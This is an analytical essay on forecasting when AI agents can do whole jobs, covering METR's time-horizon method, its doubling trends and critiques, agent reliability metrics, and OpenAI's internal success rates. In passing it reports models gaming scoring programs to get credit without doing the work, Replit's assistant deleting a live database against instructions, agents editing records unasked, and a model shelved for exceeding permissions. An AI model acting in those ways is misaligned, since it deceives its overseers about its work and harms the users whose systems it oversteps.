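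These obstacles probably justify expecting a delay of years in ordinary office work, and a longer one where the law requires a human signature. They are a weaker reason to expect decades of delay everywhere. If a complete AI bookkeeper cost a tenth of a salary, some firms would accept the risk, and their results would give insurers the track record they lack. A shortage of chips or electricity could still limit the number of AI workers. Without such a shortage, a delay of several decades in work like bookkeeping would suggest that the AI wasn't a complete worker.

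## What the length of the tasks AI completes can predict

A complete worker could take on a job that lasts a year. Forecasters most often judge how close AI is to that by using the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, devised the measure. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, private philanthropies provide most of METR's money, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash. Investors now follow METR's time-horizon chart as closely as researchers do.

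### How METR measures it

METR first chooses a set of tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. The January 2026 version has 228. The shortest tasks, such as looking up a fact, take seconds or minutes, and longer ones include training a program to classify data. Each task has written instructions and a scoring program that checks whether the result counts as a success.

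Next, METR times software engineers as they attempt the tasks. A typical task gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. For times of one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two hours and twenty minutes. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

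The AI model then attempts each task several times without help. METR ignores how long the model takes, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for five hours. It may finish in twenty minutes.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when the chance is 50% and about 1.39 when it is 80%. A higher α means a more capable model, and a higher β means that its success falls faster as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best match the recorded successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones. It then finds the value of t at which p is 50% or 80%.

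METR doesn't use release dates in this fit. It adds them only when it draws the chart, so it found the exponential growth in the data rather than assuming it. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize other parts of the method, don't dispute this.

### One model at 50%, 80% and 99%

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first horizon is 10.7 times as long as the second, which is 3.42 doublings. The logarithm of the odds of success falls from 1.39 at the shorter horizon to 0 at the longer one, so the slope β is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41. This means that each time a task doubles in length, the model's odds of success fall by a third.

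The same slope gives a task length for any success rate:

| Success rate | Odds of success | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | about 7 min |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 2 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | about 7 seconds |

The last row is unreliable because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from the two points used to fit it, where small faults in the tasks have a large effect. If 2% of the short tasks had broken scoring programs, no model could reach 99% on them without cheating. The table does show that a 50% horizon is of little use to an employer who needs near-certainty, since a model with a horizon of nearly five hours could still fail one in five half-hour tasks.

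The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also differs between models, which makes the 99% horizon even less certain. Naam gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. If it was exactly 16 hours, the ratio is 4, compared with 10.7 for Opus 4.5, and the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. With the slope from Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon would be 22 seconds.

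Some of that difference is probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that the formula usually predicts held-out results better with one slope for all models, which a METR researcher had already tried, than with a separate slope for each. With a single slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so both horizons must grow at the same rate. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* also thought the evidence that the two horizons were growing at different rates was weak.

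### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Later estimates have varied with the period and the set of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gives shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025. METR (January 2026) changed the set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new horizons fell within the old margins of error, but the recent trend became steeper.

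METR published its next large update on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

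| Period | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | about 185 days (6 months) | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days (4.5 months) | Greenblatt |
| 2024 to January 2026, new tasks | 89 days (3 months) | METR |
| Update of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | Faisal, citing The Information |

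At the first row's doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year, and at the last row's 3.6 months it grows tenfold. But the rows overlap in time and rest on different tasks, so they don't show a smooth acceleration. Greenblatt's experience also shows the risk of reading too much into a few months. He had seen reasonable arguments that larger-scale reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. When it didn't, he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, but six months later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours.

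A later model provides a test of the trend in the original paper. The paper reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra came out almost 17 months later. If horizons had doubled every seven months, its horizon would have been about nine and a half hours, but the reported figure is about 40 hours. The trend correctly predicted growth but underestimated the horizon by a factor of about four. The change in the set of tasks may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

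The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a similar pace. Naam reports a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on the index. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The two measures aren't fully independent, however, because both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

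### What could be wrong with the numbers

The main problem in 2026 was a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, and the best models were already solving some of the hardest it had. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which is more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, treated anything above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it then had.

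Adding longer tasks helps, but it makes it harder to measure how long people take to do them. Four attempts at a month-long task take about 670 hours of skilled work, while four at a year-long task take 8,000 hours and don't produce results for a year. METR therefore has to rely more on estimates as tasks get longer. An expert who guesses that a project would take a month may easily be wrong by a factor of two.

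Errors of this kind affect the horizons much more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertain human times. An error as large as the usual difference between two people could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%, since people who give up on a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

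If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same. An error changes the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks. One possible error of this kind, which ErnestScribbler raises but could not test, is that METR had stronger engineers on the harder tasks. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are for an average engineer, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR estimates.

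Length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, so much of the growth in those two years was in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. The later growth is more impressive because models kept up the pace where extra length did make tasks harder. Nobody knows what the curve looks like for tasks that take people between a week and a year.

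Agents also sometimes cheat, using a flaw in the scoring program to get credit without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol did this so often that METR's June estimate of its horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The low figure is the better guide for an employer, who needs the work done. It may still underrate the model's skill, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. The two figures are more than four doublings apart, and better statistics can't close that gap, because it depends on what METR decides to count as success.

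### From a week to a year

A full-time work year is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a 40-hour week. Going from a one-week horizon to a one-year horizon therefore takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings. That would take about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 40 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's launch in September 2026, AI would reach a one-year horizon in May 2028 at the faster rate or December 2029 at the slower one.

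Those dates are for a 50% chance of success. If the gaps between success rates stay as they were for Claude Opus 4.5, higher standards take longer:

| Success rate on year-long tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% | May 2029 | December 2031 |
| 99% | October 2031 | July 2036 |

All the doubts about the 99% horizon also apply to the bottom row. With the smaller gap estimated for Claude Mythos Preview, the row's dates would be May 2030 and late 2033. Even so, the table helps explain how people looking at the same chart can disagree by years. A company that can run a project ten times and keep the best result may care about the top row, but no company can run its payroll that way.

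The dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and the choice of success rate can matter even more. If Astra's true horizon were 20 hours instead of 40, the dates would be one doubling later, which is 3.6 or seven months depending on the doubling time used. The calculation also assumes that a year-long task is harder than a week-long one by as much as the earlier trend suggests. Long tasks could be easier than that if a year-long software project is mostly a series of week-long pieces that an agent can check as it goes. But if early mistakes stay hidden until late in the project, long tasks could be harder than the trend suggests.

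Predictions from the trend also depend on the growth continuing. Some of the recent speed probably came from companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which can't keep growing faster than their total computing power. Automated AI research could instead speed up the growth. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take people a workday, a week, a month and a year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to produce a range of dates, which accounts for the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. The study presents these dates as conditional on the trend continuing. It also fits the trend to older models only and checks it against newer ones, which is a sensible test of whether the trend has held so far but can't show that it will continue.

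A prediction about month-long tasks can be checked sooner and more easily than one about year-long tasks. Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, by early 2030. A month of work is about 167 hours, two doublings beyond a week. At the faster rate, with a doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach it in April 2027. If the best models at the end of 2027 are still limited to tasks of about 60 hours, that faster trend will have failed.

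An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would not necessarily be able to keep a firm's books for a year. The hours measure how much work a task contains, and *The Customer Is the Builder* warns against reading them as the time an agent can work unattended. An agent might finish a 2,000-hour software project in a weekend, but bookkeeping has to be done throughout the year, as suppliers change their terms and receipts go missing.

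### Whether the tasks are like ordinary work

Most criticism of the chart concerns this difference. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which otherwise accepts that METR is measuring something real, notes that a computer could score every task in the original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Companies can therefore train their models on large numbers of similar problems. The horizon might be growing quickly partly because METR measures the kind of work that companies can most easily train models to do, as Marcus and Davis also suspected in 2025.

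Timothy Lee is more concerned that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, leave out changing goals and other people. He adds that workplace tasks are often connected, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good. In METR's tasks, an agent can also usually run its program, see it fail and try again without penalty.

The human completion times are another weak point. Nathan Witkin, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, objects that METR's sample of engineers is small. Four attempts per task is not many when one engineer can easily take twice as long as another. The engineers were also new to each task. Naam, relaying a caveat from METR, says an expert in the particular field could often be much faster, by as much as ten times. A task rated at a work week could then take half a day for an employee who already knows the code. This matters a lot to a manager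 choosing between an agent and a person, because the person usually already knows the job.

METR accepts much of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues made their prediction conditional on the results carrying over to real work, and they rated their tasks for "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks but had improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. This is METR's best answer to its critics so far, although even its messiest tasks were less messy than typical office work. November's update added work that depends on judgement, on which models still did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

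The messiness rating raises the most important question for forecasts, which is whether AI's horizon on ordinary work is just shorter or also grows more slowly. Suppose AI's horizon on real office work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks but doubles just as fast. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, office work would stay a year behind. If the horizon on office work instead doubles every 12 months while METR's doubles every 3.6, the tenfold gap grows to 50-fold after one year and about 250-fold after two. The chart would then be of little use for predicting when an agent could run a firm's accounts.

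Researchers could test this by applying METR's method to a different job, such as accounting. They would collect several hundred real tasks, from coding an invoice to closing a quarter, and time how long accountants who already know the firms take to do them. Agents would do the same tasks in working systems, with missing documents and colleagues who answer late. Other accountants would judge the results without knowing who had produced them, and count a faked entry as a failure. The researchers would repeat the test with each new generation of models.

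If success fell smoothly as tasks took humans longer, and the horizon grew about tenfold in a year, that would be strong evidence that the trend carries over. Agents that completed half of two-hour tasks one autumn would complete half of 20-hour tasks the next. The 80% horizon would have to rise too, because an accountant can't rely on an agent that fails half the time. AI companies' own records are beginning to provide some evidence of this kind. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, tracks agents' success on research tasks of different lengths, but those tasks are in AI research, which is still very different from work like the van lease.

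## How consistently agents succeed

Two agents can get the same score on a benchmark that reports only average success, yet leave an accountant with very different amounts of work. Suppose each processes 1,000 of a firm's invoices a month and gets 90% right. The first gets all 100 foreign-currency invoices wrong. Once the accountant spots the pattern, she can do those herself and stop checking the other 900. The second gets a random 100 wrong, so she has to check all 1,000.

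A second attempt may fix a random error. If the agent can test its result, for example by checking that a reconciliation balances, a second independent attempt raises its success rate from 90% to 99%. Trying again doesn't help with the foreign-currency invoices. Random errors therefore matter least where checking is quick, as in much of programming, and most where checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

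### Steps and repeated runs

Small error rates compound over the steps of a task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time and any error ruins the result, the agent completes the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). With a 99% success rate per step, it completes the task 82% of the time.

An agent that notices and fixes its mistakes can succeed much more often. If the first agent repairs four out of every five errors, only 1% of its steps stay wrong, and its success rate rises from 36% to 82%. But it will sometimes "fix" steps that were right. If it also spoils 1% of its correct steps, its success rate falls to about 67%. Some errors can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, therefore treats recoverability as a separate property of systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

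To find out whether an agent repeats its successes, researchers run it several times on the same task. The usual measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which all k runs succeed. An agent with an independent 90% chance on every run gets all eight runs right only 43% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. The sorting matters because three invented agents with the same average can have very different pass^8 scores:

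| Agent | Average success | All eight runs succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always solves half, solves the rest 80% of the time | 90% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |

On METR's mostly software tasks, real agents are closer to the first row than one might expect. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Nguyen and Fithian made this observation, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) builds on it. This consistency helps an employer only if someone can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail. Running an agent twice and comparing the answers would catch some of the tasks on which its results vary, but it would miss every task that the agent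 gets wrong the same way both times.

### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far to measure these differences. Two members of the Princeton team, Kapoor and Narayanan, also argue that AI is a normal technology. The team looked at how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and other dangerous systems, and found the same four concerns in each field.

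| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome; types of action; order of actions; use of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether success survives small changes | Faulty tools; changed data formats; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
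| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how much harm it does | Compliance; severity of harm |

The robustness metrics divide an agent's accuracy after a change by its accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent is well calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent is more confident about a task it got right than about one it got wrong, so confidence assigned at random scores 0.5. An agent that claims 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the accountant choose which answers to check. The Brier score reflects both properties by averaging the squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).

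For each task, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Success rate on a task | Outcome consistency | Chance that eight runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |

The formula gives 10% success the same score as 90%, and an agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed it this way to measure consistency separately from ability, so a weak model can score almost as high as a much stronger one. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, got only 20.5% of the customer-service tasks right but scored 0.76 for outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page. GPT-5.2 was right three times as often and scored 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page.

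An early version of the formula gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers spotted the mistake, and the team corrected it. The corrected score is still slightly too high, because the team ran each task only five times. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will succeed on all five runs 59% of the time, so its average score will be about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

### Accuracy and reliability over 24 months

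Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

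The researchers ran every task five times, and again with five rewordings that imitated how people type, including typos and abbreviations. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, and renamed fields or changed date formats in the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. Another AI model checked the records of the runs for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. About three quarters of the gap in reliability between the top and bottom models comes from predictability. Consistency hardly varies with accuracy.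 The most accurate model scores 0.77 for consistency, and one that gets only 28% of tasks right scores 0.76.

Agents usually chose the same types of action from one run to the next but varied the order, and the amount of computing power they used also varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do a task. Most agents coped well with changed formats and with tool faults such as server errors. But several did noticeably worse when someone reworded the instructions, and a change as small as writing "pls" and leaving out a comma can make an agent fail.

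The results on confidence matter most for the first milestone, because an accountant can check only the doubtful cases if the agent correctly identifies them. Calibration, or how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds, has clearly improved, especially in Anthropic's models. Most recent agents are still poor at discrimination, which means being less confident on the tasks they fail than on those they complete. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models do worse than earlier ones. The most accurate model in the tracker scores 0.54 for discrimination, which is little better than guessing, and the best score for any model is 0.75.

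The final version of the study added models released in the first half of 2026. All of them were clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable. The newest model in the study is from May, so the study provides no direct evidence about GPT-6 Astra.

The study also used only two benchmarks, which cover little of what agents do, and its 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The team used one harness for each benchmark and plans to test the more capable ones that programmers use, such as Claude Code and Codex. Where possible, it turned off randomness in how models choose words, which probably makes agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. An audit found three ways agents could reach the GAIA answers during the test, including copies posted online, and the team blocked them before the final runs.

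The overall score also understates how much has changed, because even a very poor agent scores well above zero. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mostly because it kept failing, and its robustness was high because it had little accuracy to lose. The gap to a perfect score is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half, from 0.31 for the least reliable model to 0.13 for the most reliable. "Small improvements" therefore understates the progress, although the remaining errors could still be the hardest to remove.

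### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he assumed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time the work would take a person. Its chance of success then halves at regular intervals, as a radioactive substance decays. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. In general, its success rate on a task of length t is

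S(t) = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

The half-life is the same as METR's 50% horizon, and the model predicts every other horizon from it. For example, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5).

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

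The first prediction is within the margin of error, but the second is more than three times too long. Given how well Opus 4.5 did on long tasks, it failed on short ones much more often than it would have with a fixed failure rate. One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, perhaps because agents are most likely to fail before they have found the right files and understood the request.

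Hamilton (2026) tested this idea by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose risk of failure changes with age:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with time if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were clearly below 1 for every model, and most were close to 0.6. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his original model was probably wrong. For people, k was about 0.37. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

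The mismatch could also arise because some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, with equal numbers of each. It completes 59% of one-hour tasks. A single fixed failure rate would imply 35% for two-hour tasks (0.59²), but the agent completes 47% of them, because most of its successes are on the easy ones. Its failure rate therefore appears to fall with time, even though it is constant within each task.

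Zhao proves that curves like METR's can't distinguish between these explanations, however good the data, but repeated runs can help. If an agent's failure rate within each task is constant, it is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as once at an equally tricky four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be a quarter of the ordinary one, or shorter if the failure rate falls during the task. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose figures Zhao quotes, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests that failure rates don't fall within tasks and may even rise, as they would if early mistakes caused later ones.

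Zhao's own analysis suggests the same for each of the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result disappears when he uses only the tasks on which METR timed people, and all his results depend on assumptions he can't test. So it is still unclear whether an agent that has started well is safer to leave alone.

This uncertainty greatly affects forecasts of near-perfect agents. For Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's curve gives about seven seconds. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long as METR's kind of curve does. These figures are too uncertain to predict when an agent could run a payroll. Giving agents many short tasks and counting the failures would measure their reliability directly.

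### Staying within instructions

An agent can get the right result and still do something its user didn't allow. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller already knows the booking number. The caller in the example is the passenger, but an agent that skips the check could also change a booking for a thief. In one of the real incidents they discuss, Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

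In their tests, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The most accurate model followed all the rules in 99% of tasks. That is still a poor record for an agent that works alone, since it would complete 100 tasks without a violation only about 37% of the time. The team leaves safety out of its overall score and reports it separately, because an average can hide how bad the rare failures are. An agent that does 99 tasks perfectly and deletes the accounts on the hundredth would still score 0.99 for safety.

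More capable agents can overstep in new ways. *gpt 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports a test by Toloka, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Toloka gave the models 711 office tasks and graded them only by the final state of the database. Versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 3.7 and 8.7 percentage points below GPT-5.5, though they beat it on most public tests of agents. On tasks where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures came from unnecessary actions or wrong entries. For example, a bookkeeping agent might post the right invoice correctly and then edit the supplier's record without being asked.

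In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A developer has to set a much stricter standard for this than a single customer would. If a model were given ten million tasks a day and exceeded its permissions in one out of 10,000, there would be 1,000 incidents a day. OpenAI's decision shows that a leading developer was willing to hold back a new model over this problem, but not how common the problem is.

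### Whether reliability follows from capability

Some forecasters expect reliability to come with general progress, while others think it needs separate work. Which view is right affects when agents will be consistent across domains. It also affects when general intelligence will work in the real world, if consistency counts as part of general intelligence, as it does for Hassabis.

One argument is that general progress will make agents consistent, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord's half-life model explains this, because if the failure rate per minute halves every seven months, every horizon doubles in the same time. At that rate, cutting failures from one in ten to one in 100 takes about 23 months, or about 12 if the failure rate halves every 3.6 months.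 On this view, agents will eventually reach any standard of reliability, but the slow improvement of self-driving cars suggests that this can take much longer than the early trend implies.

The Princeton data somewhat support this view, since the six most reliable models are also the six most accurate. But this overlap is partly a result of the scoring method. An agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so it would seem to become more predictable as its accuracy rose, even if it never learned to recognize its mistakes.

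Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument from perfect accuracy is true but of little practical use. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and people give them harder work as they improve, so two agents with the same accuracy can still differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them. They also suspect that calibration and safety improved because companies deliberately trained for them, and that consistency and discrimination lagged because companies did not.

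That explanation is plausible, but the lack of progress in consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. When an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, then returns to 0.64 as the success rate reaches 90%. So while agents are learning to do a set of tasks, we would expect a period in which accuracy rises and consistency doesn't. The lack of progress in discrimination is harder to explain this way, because nothing in its formula keeps it low as accuracy rises.

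Outcome consistency won't settle the dispute at high accuracy either, because an agent that gets 95% of runs right must score at least 0.81 however its failures are spread. Researchers would learn more by comparing agents of equal accuracy, one of them trained specifically to repeat its successes and flag likely mistakes. If that agent did much better on unfamiliar tasks, separate work would clearly be worth the effort. Researchers could also test each new generation of models on the same set of ordinary office tasks to see whether discrimination and resistance to rewording improve without special training. They would need many more than five runs per task, since 95% confidence in a 99% success rate takes about 300 successes in a row, by the same arithmetic as for the hospital's drug doses.

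## How agents do on real work compared with benchmarks

In 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish how often agents succeed at tasks that the companies' own employees need done. Nobody designed these tasks as a test, though they aren't ordinary office tasks either. On this work, people can trust agents only with much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest.

### What OpenAI counted

In September, OpenAI described how it measures how often coding agents succeed in everyday use. An AI classifier reviews coding-agent sessions from OpenAI's research organization, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and its monthly chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure as well as scientists.

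In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in to help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The update that OpenAI published on 18 November counts only what agents finished on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
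| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task agents could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers might have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Suppose that in March half the tasks were easy, with agents succeeding on 40% of them, and half were hard, with agents succeeding on 6%. The overall success rate would be 23%. If researchers then learned to choose tasks better and made 80% of them easy, the rate would rise to 33% even if the agents had not improved. But people also attempt harder tasks as their tools improve. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating longer and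 more high-level tasks than before, which would hold the success rate down. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

The success rate also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A classifier can usually tell whether a program ran, but it often can't tell whether a proposed experiment was a good idea. So even these records of real work probably lean towards tasks with a clear result, as benchmarks do, and the success rate on everything researchers asked for could be lower.

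The October figures don't contradict OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human help and doesn't require any particular success rate. By the standard of the first milestone, though, a system that finishes a day's work alone about one time in three still needs a lot of supervision.

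### Success by type of work

The average hides very large differences between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its report that TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) list:

| Type of work | Success without human help |
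|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The rates for monitoring and for serving code cover 1 August to 18 October. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so the rows may overlap. They also mix tasks of different lengths, and agents may do well at monitoring partly because each check is short.

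Even so, agents generally do best when they read something and report on it, and worst when they build or change something that other systems depend on. An agent that watches a training run has to notice that a curve looks wrong, while one that changes the serving software has to write code that works with everything around it. Similarly, an agent in the twenty-person firm would be good at spotting that the bank balance doesn't match the books, but much less dependable at making the correction.

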